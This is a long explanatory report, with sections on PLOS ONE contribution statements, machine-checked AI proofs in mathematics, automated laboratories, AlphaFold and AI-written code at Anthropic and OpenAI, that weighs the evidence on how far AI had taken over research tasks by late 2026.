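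Contribution statements give some idea of who did the work on a paper, which author counts don't show. PLOS ONE, a large journal that covers most of science, asks authors to state who filled each of 14 standard roles, such as conceptualization, software, formal analysis and writing the first draft. Bianchini and Coroama collected these statements from 117,211 papers published from 2018 to 2025 and grouped the roles into six activities: ideation, data and coding, execution (running and analysing the study), writing, coordination, and funding and resources.

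Bianchini and Coroama expected LLMs to reduce the number of people on each task. This effect is separate from task opening and task closing, which concern who is able to do a task. If an LLM gives a biologist some of the skills of a programmer and an editor, she needs fewer colleagues. LLMs also make it easier to explain code and results to whoever does the next step, so she doesn't have to stay involved just to answer questions. In theory, then, scientists could end up doing fewer kinds of work even though LLMs make them able to do more.

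They used an event study, which compares a measure before and after a dated event. For each year, they estimated how the share of a team credited with an activity differed from its 2022 level, after adjusting for field, team size, experience and international collaboration. They also fitted a straight line to the 2018 to 2021 results and extended it to 2025 to see whether later years departed from the old trend.

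By 2025, the share of the team credited with writing was 2.7 percentage points below its 2022 level. The share credited with ideation was down 2.6 points, coordination 1.4 and execution 0.9. Participation in data and coding had been rising but stalled and ended near its 2022 level. The average author had taken part in roughly 3.2 of the six activities, and that number fell by about 0.08. Co-authors' activities also overlapped slightly less.

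These are small changes. In a team of ten, a fall of 2.6 points means that about one fewer person gets credit for ideation in every four papers.

Zheng and colleagues kept the 14 roles separate and found a similar pattern. The average author had 4.78 roles in 2022 and 4.56 in 2025. Papers listed slightly fewer distinct roles, but most of the decline came from authors sharing roles less often. Software was one of the few roles that became more common, appearing in 43.4% of papers after 2022, up from 40.6% in the three years before. It was also more common in papers with stronger signs of AI writing.

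This is hardly independent confirmation, however. Of the 137,120 papers in this part of their study, 94% came from PLOS journals, so the two studies probably use mostly the same data.

### Do established teams resist change?

Bianchini and Coroama found that the changes were concentrated in newly formed teams. Among established teams, none of the six activities departed significantly from its earlier trend. They suggest that people who have worked together before have settled habits about who does what, which take effort to change. Paul David described the same difficulty among factory owners switching to electric motors.

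Only 14,983 papers came from established teams, compared with 102,228 from new ones, so a small change among established teams would be harder to detect. But a direct comparison also shows a difference. Participation in ideation fell 2.1 points more in new teams than in established ones over the whole period, and leaving out the years around the pandemic barely changes this figure. This is probably the strongest evidence in the study, because a change in the journal's rules that affected all authors equally would cancel out.

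Even so, "newly formed" is a broad label, because Bianchini and Coroama count a team as established only if exactly the same authors have published together before. If the cell biology group publishes a paper with one new doctoral student, it counts as newly formed, even if the other five authors have worked together for a decade. About nine in ten papers come from newly formed teams by this definition.

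If habits hold teams back, new teams whose members have more shared history should change less. Bianchini and Coroama tested this by grouping new teams by how many members had worked together before, and found no smooth pattern. Participation in writing fell below its trend even where half to three-quarters of the members had earlier ties. The researchers could not follow the same teams over time, because only 213 had published in PLOS ONE both before and after ChatGPT. Teams that stay together may simply differ from those that don't. They are smaller, for example, and each member takes part in more of the work.

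### Why do the studies reach different verdicts?

The papers' results differ less than their titles suggest. Bekkerman and colleagues report 45 tests, covering nine measures of text and layout in each of five disciplines, for the papers they studied. Fifteen tests show a significant change in trend in 2022, when chance alone should produce fewer than one. Nine of the fifteen are in the health and life sciences. In the health sciences, the average reference list grew by 0.9 entries a year before the change and 2.6 a year after it.

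The number of papers also broke its trend in eight of 25 combinations of discipline and region, a substantial minority. Four of these were in computer science. Asia's yearly output in that field had been growing by about 1,000 papers a year, but after 2022 it grew by about 4,500 a year. Bekkerman and colleagues attribute this acceleration to LLMs. They explain many of the other breaks, perhaps correctly, by standard formats, the pandemic or the late arrival of AI-assisted literature searches in biomedicine.

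Their tests can also miss real changes, because they have only three years of data after 2022. The average life sciences paper grew by 230 words a year before then and by 539 words a year afterward, but this did not count as a break in the trend.

Bianchini and Coroama's study has the opposite problem. With 117,211 papers, a difference of one percentage point between years is easily statistically significant. But the papers come from only eight years, and something that affects every paper in a year is still a single event, however many papers there are. Bekkerman and colleagues show how misleading a large sample can be. When they tested topic diversity on 5.5 million individual pairs of papers instead of yearly averages, they found a highly significant bend in 2022 in every discipline, but they also found one in every discipline when they tested for a bend in 2019 instead.

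The roles in PLOS ONE changed by only a few per cent. Bianchini and Coroama can detect a change that small, and they call it reorganisation. Bekkerman and colleagues had eleven yearly averages to work with and would probably have counted the same change as continuity.

### Did ChatGPT cause the changes?

ChatGPT became available to almost all scientists at once, so there is no unaffected group to compare them with. Something else that changed around the end of 2022 could have produced the same break in the data. Bianchini and Coroama acknowledge this, but say they know of no other development that could explain the size, timing and pattern of the changes.

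One obvious possible explanation is the end of the pandemic. If the pandemic disrupted how teams worked and they then went back to their old habits, participation in 2025 would differ from 2022 but not from 2018. Bianchini and Coroama tested this by also comparing 2018–19 with 2024–25. Both columns give the change in the share of a team credited with each activity, in percentage points.

| Activity | 2022 to 2025 | 2018–19 to 2024–25 |
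|---|---|---|
| Ideation | −2.6 | −2.2 |
| Execution | −0.9 | −2.2 |
| Coordination | −1.4 | −0.7 |
| Writing | −2.7 | +0.8 |
| Data and coding | About 0 | +1.8 |

Slightly more of each team took part in writing in 2024–25 than before the pandemic, so the fall in writing disappears in this comparison. Roles as a whole barely changed, with the average author taking part in 3.22 of the six activities before the pandemic and 3.21 in 2024–25. Adjusting for team size and other differences gives a drop of 0.04. Roles became broader up to 2022 and then narrowed again. The trend line that Bianchini and Coroama extend to 2025 also depends on the pandemic, because two of its four years are 2020 and 2021.

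The evidence of change is strongest for ideation. Participation in ideation was flat until 2022 and then fell, and it is more than two points lower in both comparisons. Participation in execution is also lower in both, but it may already have been declining slightly. This differs somewhat from Bianchini and Coroama's prediction that effects would be strongest in data analysis, coding and writing, where LLMs are most useful, and more moderate in ideation. They cite OpenAI's records, in which only about 7% of researchers' ChatGPT requests were about ideas and hypotheses, compared with more than 30% for writing and communication.

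The more detailed data from Zheng and colleagues suggest that not everything went back to normal. They measured how similar co-authors' roles were, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average rose from 0.371 in 2020 to 0.379 in 2022, then fell to 0.357 in 2025. Much of the research published in 2020 must have been done before the pandemic, so the fall below the 2020 level suggests some new change. However, the pattern appears the same in papers with many and few signs of AI writing. Either something other than LLMs is responsible, or AI writing is a poor guide to whether a team used LLMs for anything else.

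The pandemic also makes paper counts harder to interpret. Biomedical output from Asia seemed to leap in 2023, but Bekkerman and colleagues attribute this to an unusually slow 2022. They find that the overall trend from 2021 to 2024 is almost a straight line.

Because of publication delays, it is doubtful that any change in teamwork caused by LLMs would appear in papers as early as late 2022, when ChatGPT was released. A study can take years and peer review adds months, so most teams that published in 2023 must have divided up their work before ChatGPT existed. Any effect of LLMs on the division of labour should therefore be weak in papers from 2023 and grow over the next two years. The wording of papers could change much sooner, because authors can use an LLM to polish a finished manuscript in an afternoon.

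Changes at the journals could also look like changes in science, as the boilerplate in biomedical papers did. Between 2018 and 2025, the number of engineering papers in PLOS ONE doubled to 1,034 a year, while the number in biochemistry and related fields fell by more than half. Bianchini and Coroama adjust for field, but they can't fully adjust for a change in which engineers or biochemists publish there.

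Comparisons between fields give mixed evidence on whether AI has changed research topics and teams. Computer scientists were early users of LLMs, yet their papers departed from the old trend on only two of eight measures of participation and specialisation. Medicine departed on all eight, but it has thirteen times as many papers as computer science, which makes small changes easier to detect. Economics, whose researchers are among the keenest users of AI, departed on six despite having fewer papers than computer science.

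### Has practice changed as much as writing?

Contribution statements record whether a person took part in a task, but not how long it took or how much of it a machine did. Bianchini and Coroama, who propose that authors report AI's part in each role, rated Claude as having done most of the programming, data curation and charts for their own paper. Under the standard rules, Coroama would receive credit for all three. If every team in PLOS ONE worked this way, AI could do most of their programming without changing the contribution statements.

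The data also end too early to show much about agents. By Yang's count, few scientists were using agents even in early 2026, and papers published in 2025 mostly report work from earlier years. The three studies therefore cover the chatbot period, when AI mainly assisted people.

Scientists now publish in more fields but do slightly fewer things on each paper. Both changes would happen if people joined more projects and contributed one skill to each. In the cell biology group, the postdoctoral researcher who once took a single study from design to first draft might now analyse images for three groups, one of them in an engineering department. LLMs could encourage this by making unfamiliar research easier to understand, but remote meetings and pressure to publish could have the same effect.

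The division of labour has changed far less than writing has. By the end of 2025 it had shifted by a few per cent, partly back to its pre-pandemic pattern, and the evidence is too weak to call this a visible shift. The wider range of fields probably is a visible shift, although its cause is uncertain. The person in the worked example should therefore treat these studies as close to a finding of no shift in how teams work. Almost none of the teams in the data had agents that could take over a whole task, so she should use the probabilities that allow for long lags, which only modestly lower her confidence that automation is near.

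## Has AI taken over research tasks in mathematics and the laboratory sciences?

In 2026, AI systems began to take over whole research tasks in mathematics. AI models proved conjectures that had been open for decades, and according to the companies, people did little more than choose the problems and prepare the write-ups. Nothing comparable has happened in laboratory work.

One likely reason is that a computer can check a proof, while the cell biology group has to grow its cultures before it knows whether an idea was right. Quick checks help people trust a result and let AI models improve by trial and error, as Hindustan Times' *Scientifically Speaking: As AI cracks hard Math, how will my son’s generation thrive?* explains.

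### What does a machine-checked proof guarantee?

Lean is a programming language for mathematical statements and proofs. To formalise a proof, someone translates it into Lean and breaks it into steps so basic that a computer can verify each one. If Lean accepts every step, the code almost certainly proves the statement at the top of the file. Lean doesn't check whether that statement is the one mathematicians care about, or whether a paper published alongside the code contains the same argument.

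The second gap has already caused trouble. In September 2026, OpenAI released a proof of one version of the Navier–Stokes problem, a $1 million Millennium Prize Problem that asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't match the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen still thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

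Verification went better for the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the zeros of a function that governs how prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof he had developed with Claude. The next day, volunteers who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, declared it correct. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, explains how they checked it. Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

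Outsiders therefore don't have to trust Anthropic that the proof is right, but they do have to rely on Alpöge's account of who found it. He says he steered the project toward a promising approach and Claude then made advances beyond his own command of the mathematics. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that no person fully understands the proof yet, and that the institute behind the prize has not decided whether to award it.

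### How well have OpenAI's 722 manuscripts held up?

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, produced by an unreleased model that had tried about 4,000 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 and solutions to special cases of another 27%. The claimed full solutions number about 235, or 6% of the problems the model tried.

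About 42% of the 372 main results, or roughly 156, came with a complete Lean proof, though Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* gives the share as about a third. When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others and said that its own audit had found the problems, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are about 2% of the collection, but the error rate could be much higher because experts have not yet read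 most of the manuscripts closely.

Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports reactions to 700 AI-generated mathematics papers published by OpenAI. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but he worries about the more than half that have no Lean proof. He thinks some of those will contain errors, possibly serious ones. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop, while Hector Pasten in Chile found that the papers he looked at cited other people's work better than he was used to.

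One of the most striking results has strong support. In October, the model proved that the function in the Riemann hypothesis has no zeros in a region where nobody had been able to rule them out, and an outsider repeated the Lean check. Six weeks later, Alpöge proved the full hypothesis, which implies the October result.

Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve. A list of successes shows what AI can do at its best, but a mathematician deciding whether to give it her own problem needs to know how often it fails.

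Epoch AI built a better test of this. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on the hundreds of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, chose 68 that were open in August 2026 and seemed especially hard and interesting. Each model got one attempt per problem, with $300 of computing and 72 hours, and had to write its proof in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems and that four other models solved none.

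With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five of the 68. The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 per solved problem. More attempts helped less than one might expect. Astra solved one problem in all six of its attempts, once for only $47, but 172 attempts on most of the unsolved problems produced nothing. The requirement to use Lean may also have prevented some solutions. When an earlier OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, the ordinary proof took 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines because it had to include a proof of a deep result that Mathlib lacked.

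The result of two in 68 was soon out of date. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the problems had been solved by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's October release. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each result in that release cost $100 to $1,000 in computing, though this may not include translating the proofs into Lean. If the estimate is right, the gain came more from a better model than from a bigger budget.

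| Test | Date (2026) | Problems | Solved | How checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Proof, best entry | June | 10 unpublished research problems | 6 or 7 | Expert graders |
| First Proof, best entry | October | 10 unpublished research problems | 9 | Expert graders |
| Epoch AI, fixed budget | September | 68 Erdős problems | 2 | Lean |
| Epoch AI, all attempts | September | 68 Erdős problems | 5 | Lean |
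| OpenAI's release | October | About 4,000 | About 235 in full, by OpenAI's count | Lean for about 42% of the published results |

The success rates differ mainly because the problems are different. The First Proof problems come up in ordinary research, and AI now solves nearly all of them, while Bloom chose problems that people had failed to solve for years.

### What do mathematicians do differently?

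Most mathematicians who describe their daily work still use AI as an assistant. In Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, the most common use the reporter came across was learning techniques from unfamiliar areas. Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student, used to face a 500-page textbook without knowing whether it would help him. Now AI directs him to the results he needs. The Indian Express' *‘Like a conversation with a fellow mathematician over coffee’* reports that Kaneenika Sinha, who teaches in Pune, asks AI for explanations and examples and brainstorms research questions with it. *Large Language Models in Math* (2026), a guide by a working mathematician, recommends having an LLM look for mistakes in ideas one only half understands.

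Some researchers have handed over more of their work to AI. In May 2026, Kearns and Roth reported in *How AI is Changing the Nature of Mathematical Research* that AI could write rigorous proofs from a high-level sketch. A researcher who works this way still decides how the argument should go but no longer fills in the details, which used to take much of the time.

OpenAI and Anthropic have kept the strongest systems for internal use, so few mathematicians can hand a whole problem over to them. Each company has promised $5 million to a fund that gives some researchers access. But in Infobae's *Matemáticos temen que OpenAI y Anthropic controlen quién accede a los hallazgos* (2026), Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London, who was born in Romania, points out that no institution there can apply. A survey of ordinary mathematics departments could therefore find that AI mostly assists mathematicians,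 even while AI companies automate the central task of the field.

Formalisation is the clearest case of a task that has moved from people to machines. It used to be slow, tedious work for experts. In September, Anthropic announced that a group of agents had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. In November, it said it could do this in 30 hours. The start-up Axiom Math then formalised the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof is spread over tens of thousands of pages and had never been fully understood by any one person, and found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers in the process. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who had been working on formalising Fermat's Last Theorem himself, now expects AI to formalise new research as people produce it.

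Under the task model, people whose work AI takes over should move to the bottleneck tasks that remain. In mathematics, the main one seems to be understanding. Bryna Kra, a former president of the American Mathematical Society, finds that the ideas in the AI proofs she has examined are hard to find, so someone has to rewrite the proofs more clearly. Her comments come from a Guardian article on mathematicians' reactions, which the Greek news site OT.gr summarised in November 2026. The summary also contrasts two earlier results that Alpöge obtained with AI. Mathematicians quickly understood his counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which showed that they had been approaching the problem in the wrong way. A month later he made a large advance on Hadamard matrices, but they had no idea how it had been achieved.

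*From Solving to “Digesting”* (Nautilus, 2026), by a mathematician with 45 years' experience, describes mathematicians' work as moving from solving problems to digesting solutions. A small market for this work already exists. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, said that Anthropic pays mathematicians to formalise and write up its models' solutions. He objected that this lets the company choose who writes the paper.

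### Has refereeing, training or the choice of problems changed?

Refereeing has begun to change for the most prominent results. A journal editor normally picks anonymous reviewers. When OpenAI announced in October that its model had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, an assumption behind hundreds of computer science papers, the company itself invited outside experts to study the proof, including two of the people who had proposed the hypothesis. They stressed that their involvement didn't certify the result, and one said they were working unpaid, according to SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999*.

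Five physicists are examining another result, a 1,147-page proof that certain theories in particle physics are mathematically sound. OpenAI is keeping the proof private until they are convinced, so nobody else can check it for mistakes. The day before the announcement, an independent panel at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton advised against this kind of arrangement, warning that when companies choose who sees a result first, access becomes unequal and the companies benefit from the experts' reputations.

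Journal referees can't easily review hundreds of such manuscripts. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) quotes a mathematician who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as an editor, he would have binned it. Lean can verify a result without anyone reading the paper, but it can't show whether the result is interesting or help anyone build on it.

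Doctoral training depends on problems hard enough to be worth publishing and easy enough for a beginner. AI can now solve many of them, according to the Nautilus article. Sinha says that doctoral students in India are nervous about discussing unfinished work in case someone uses AI to finish it first. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, propose that departments judge candidates more by talks, discussion and oral examinations, and less by papers. Hiring runs on a yearly cycle, so even departments that agree with this proposal would not have had time to act on it by the end of 2026.

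Researchers' choice of problems is changing, partly because AI has already solved some of them. Hugo Duminil-Copin, who won a Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, wept when OpenAI's October release included solutions to many of the problems he was working on. He soon recovered, and now sees a chance for mathematicians to spend more time explaining their subject to other scientists and the public. AI may also have started to choose problems. Some of the questions in the October release were so specialised, or so contrary to expert opinion, that several mathematicians doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. OpenAI did not respond when Scientific American asked about this.

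All this is testimony, mostly from well-known mathematicians and mostly from the few weeks after October, so it can't show how the average mathematician's week has changed. The best figure for the whole field is still the 11.9% excess of mathematics papers that Nee and colleagues found on arXiv, but their count ended in August, before the largest results. The person in the worked example should therefore expect any real shift in mathematics to become visible soon, and should give more weight to a survey from 2027 than to one from 2025.

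### Can an LLM turn a beginner into a laboratory scientist?

The best test of LLMs in laboratory work is a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with LLMs or with the internet alone. Each person attempted a series of practical biology tasks over several weeks. Only 5.2% of the LLM group completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of the internet group.

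Those percentages are four people out of 77 and five out of 76, a difference of one person. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the completion rate. The LLM group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, including growing cells, but chance could explain those differences too.

The result fits the idea that the beginners weren't held back by a lack of written advice. Someone who has read a perfect explanation of how to keep cells alive can still contaminate the dish. But the trial gave novices models from mid-2025, which could solve far fewer research problems in mathematics than those of late 2026. We can infer little from it about what an experienced biologist could do with current agents, and nothing about robots.

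### What did structural biologists do after AlphaFold?

AlphaFold comes closer to automating a laboratory task. This Google DeepMind system predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence. Working out one shape by experiment can take months or years. AlphaFold 2, released in 2021, predicts many shapes in minutes, and Google DeepMind has since published more than 200 million predictions. If the predictions simply replaced experiments, structural biologists should have done fewer experiments.

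They seem to have done more. The Innovation Growth Lab, which studies innovation policy, found that researchers who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more new experimental structures, and that these were more likely to differ from known ones. Google DeepMind, which developed AlphaFold, has an interest in publicising this finding and has done so. As with comparisons of LLM users and other scientists, the tool may not have caused all of the increase, because laboratories that were about to expand may have adopted AlphaFold sooner.

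The increase is plausible because a predicted protein shape helps with the experiment itself. X-rays scattered by a protein crystal don't provide enough information to reconstruct the protein's shape directly, so crystallographers usually start from a rough model and refine it until it fits the data. Before AlphaFold, they often had to find a similar protein whose shape was already known or do extra experiments. Now they can often start from AlphaFold's prediction.

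Experiments are still necessary because AlphaFold's predictions are sometimes wrong. Terwilliger and colleagues (2023) compared them with experimental data and put their conclusion in the title, *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination*. Some details didn't match even where AlphaFold was very confident. Such details matter in drug design because a drug has to fit a particular pocket in the protein.

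Structural biologists therefore kept doing experiments but changed what they used them for. A team that no longer needs to spend a year working out the shape of one ordinary protein can study how several proteins fit together, or how one changes shape when it binds a drug. The profession remained but its work changed, much as the task model predicts when AI takes over one task and leaves related tasks to people.

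### Do automated laboratories work?

In an automated laboratory, AI software chooses an experiment, robots carry it out and the software interprets the result. The best-known example is the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. It mixes and heats powders to make inorganic materials, examines the products with X-rays and adjusts the recipe if the first attempt fails. Szymanski and colleagues (2023) reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that the A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days.

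Independent chemists then reviewed the data and concluded that the A-Lab had not discovered any new materials (Leeman et al., 2024, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*). They found that its software could not analyse the X-ray patterns reliably. They also found that the predictions that had supplied its targets were based on the wrong assumption that each element sits in its own fixed positions in the crystal. Different elements often share positions, and many of the supposedly new compounds were probably known materials with their atoms mixed in this way.

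The A-Lab's robots did the physical work day and night for more than two weeks, but its software accepted bad results when identifying what they had made, and people had to find the mistakes afterwards. In mathematics, by contrast, Lean can reject a bad proof before anyone announces it. A laboratory that automates experiments without a reliable check gives its scientists more results to inspect, which may or may not leave them better off.

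### The materials study that MIT disavowed

In late 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student in economics at MIT, released a study that seemed to show how automation changes a scientist's job. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* described 1,018 scientists at a large American company that had introduced an AI tool for designing materials. It reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents.

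It also reported a large change in how the scientists spent their time. AI supposedly took over 57% of the work of generating ideas, so they spent more of their week judging the candidates it suggested. Those with good judgement nearly doubled their output, while the weakest third gained little. 82% of the scientists enjoyed their work less. Two prominent MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, praised the study, and newspapers covered it widely.

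In January 2025, a computer scientist who knew the materials field contacted Acemoglu and Autor to question whether the laboratory and its tool could be as described. The two took the concerns to MIT, which carried out a confidential review. In May 2025, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the origin of the data or the truth of the research, and asked arXiv to take the paper down. It also said that Toner-Rodgers was no longer at the university. It did not publish details of the review, citing student privacy.

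The study should no longer count as evidence either way. Scientists elsewhere may well be moving from generating ideas to judging them, as many mathematicians say they are, but no reliable data support the precise figures, including the 57%, that made the claim persuasive.

The episode also shows how much influence one study can have when direct evidence is scarce. Companies rarely let economists see how their scientists spend their time, so other researchers could not easily repeat the study. Because its results matched what theory predicted, readers also had less reason to doubt them.

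### Who discovered the enzyme system?

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic's scientists had asked Claude to find interesting new examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. About 950 agents searched a large genetic database for 21 hours and picked the 20 most promising candidates. One agent found a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an unusual reverse transcriptase. Anthropic said that such an analysis would take an experienced scientist weeks or months, and that its staff had given only high-level direction, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*.

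Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had been studying the same system for four years. They had not published their findings, but they had used Claude for three years to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared key results with it. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he raised the possibility that Anthropic had used this material to train later models. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any users' conversations and that its biologists had no access to them.

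No public evidence shows that Mestre's work reached the model. But outsiders can't rule it out either, since they can't inspect the training data, and Anthropic's report did not include the exact prompts. A similar dispute followed OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. Alpöge and another mathematician, Tristan Buckmaster, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denied. (Alpöge works for one of OpenAI's main competitors.)

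Even if the agents worked entirely independently, it is hard to say how much of the discovery was theirs. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that Anthropic acknowledged earlier researchers had already identified the enzyme. People also chose the subject and carried out the laboratory experiments. The agents searched the sequences, noticed the pattern and suggested what it might mean. This automated a real research task, which might once have taken someone in Mestre's position months.

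"Claude-led" could therefore be a fair description of the search but misleading about the research as a whole. This matters for measuring automation because a company, a rival scientist and a journal could each report a different share of AI work for the same project. A record of which steps the agents took, what they were given at the start and where people intervened would narrow the disagreement but would not settle how much each step was worth.

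Aaron Engelhart, a biologist at the University of Minnesota who was not involved in the work, called the results interesting but preliminary. Nobody has yet established what the system does or whether it can edit genes. Finding out will take more experiments, which may be the most difficult part.

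## How has work changed inside AI companies?

If AI takes over research anywhere, the change should appear early at the companies that build it, because their experiments can be quick. An AI researcher can often try a new training method on a small model overnight, while a cell biologist has to wait for cultures to grow.

Researchers at AI companies work mostly in code. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September account of how the company's researchers use agents, lists the main steps. Researchers design an improvement, write tests to judge it, build the infrastructure to try it at scale, catch bugs, and add the ideas that work to a main training run. They do all of this at a computer, and the result is often a number that goes up or down. They also build the tools they use, so they get new models before anyone else and can fix whatever slows them down.

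Researchers at AI companies have to wait for computing power. Testing an idea at full scale can occupy thousands of chips for weeks, so they wait for large training runs much as biologists wait for cell cultures to grow.

The most detailed data on how this work has changed come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which both sell the agents they are measuring.

### How much of the code does AI write?

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's shared codebase in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic previewed Claude Code in February 2025. The company counts only the lines it can trace to Claude, so it misses some of Claude's work. Other software generates some of the remaining lines, so people write less than the other 20%. Anthropic's leaders have put Claude's share at 90% or more, but their figure includes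 scripts and experimental code.

Anthropic was well ahead of other companies in the share of its code written by AI. Fortune (2026) reported in January 2026 that the company-wide share was 70% to 90%. Microsoft's chief executive had put his company's share at about 30% in April 2025, and a study in *Science* found that AI wrote about 29% of the Python functions it examined from US programmers on GitHub.

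The share of code Claude writes doesn't show who did the thinking. If an engineer spends a morning deciding how to fix a fault and then has Claude write the 400 lines, Claude gets credit for all 400. The count would be the same if Claude had also found the fault.

The number of lines of code each engineer merges is better evidence that work has changed, because Anthropic has records from before it had capable agents. Engineers merged about the same amount of code per day from 2021 to 2024. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much as in 2024. That is a visible change in how they work, but Anthropic says the figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it doesn't measure the quality of the code.

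In March 2026, Anthropic also surveyed 130 people on its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the company's best model as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat smaller. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, criticised an earlier staff survey that Anthropic used in a report on risks. It objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them, and noted that people find it hard to judge how much AI helps them.

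### What does it mean for Claude to "lead" research?

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The word has a definition here, although the meaning of "Claude-led" was unclear in the enzyme dispute. Epoch AI had divided an AI company's work into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 by how far AI automates it, and Anthropic applied the same kind of scale to its own work.

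Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains the levels of AI involvement. At level 0, AI plays no part. At level 3, it "collaborates", doing large chunks of the work under close human direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At level 5, it works with no person involved. In August, more than 90% of Anthropic's research and development was at level 3 or above, but Claude had not reached level 5 in any area the company measured.

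Level 3 means extensive assistance, and level 4 means close to automation. So by Anthropic's count, AI comes close to automating about a quarter of the work and assists with most of the rest.

Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, which is an obvious weakness. The line between "large chunks" and "most of the task" is also unclear, and a model that rates too generously would put too much of the work at level 4. But the same bias would have raised the February figure too, so it alone can't explain a rise from under 1% to 26%. Either Claude's role grew a lot in six months or the way Anthropic rated it changed.

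### What is OpenAI's "research intern"?

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern. It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI chose the definition, made the measurements and judged the result. The definition doesn't specify how often the system has to succeed.

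The intern often needs direction, according to OpenAI's own data. The company used an AI classifier to estimate how long each task would take a person and whether the agent had succeeded. Over six months, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated at four to eight hours. That figure doesn't cover failed tasks or longer ones, such as those that would take a person several days.

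OpenAI reports that success rates generally rose between January and July. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, also from September, the technology writer Ramez Naam interpreted OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. A flat success rate wouldn't prove that the agents had stopped improving, because researchers have been giving them more complex tasks. But it would weaken any claim that the agents were close to working alone.

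OpenAI's most quoted figure is that in mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* says this measures how much work people hand over, not how many researchers the agents could replace. The figure also sounds larger than it is because a workday here is eight hours. A researcher who keeps one agent running constantly gets three agent workdays every 24 hours, even if the agent spends most of that time on a failed approach.

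### What do the researchers do all day?

At the start of 2026, the typical OpenAI researcher made only modest use of coding agents. By mid-August, the median researcher's agents were using more than $600 of computing a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. That would come to about $150,000 over a working year, roughly the cost of another employee. The heaviest-using tenth of researchers used more than $7,000 a day.

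In January they used agents mainly to write code. By August they were also using agents much more for technical help and for monitoring training runs. High-level planning still made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote, and OpenAI says people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

Some of the change is in how colleagues interact. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts to one of the main internal technical support channels also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that replaced it.

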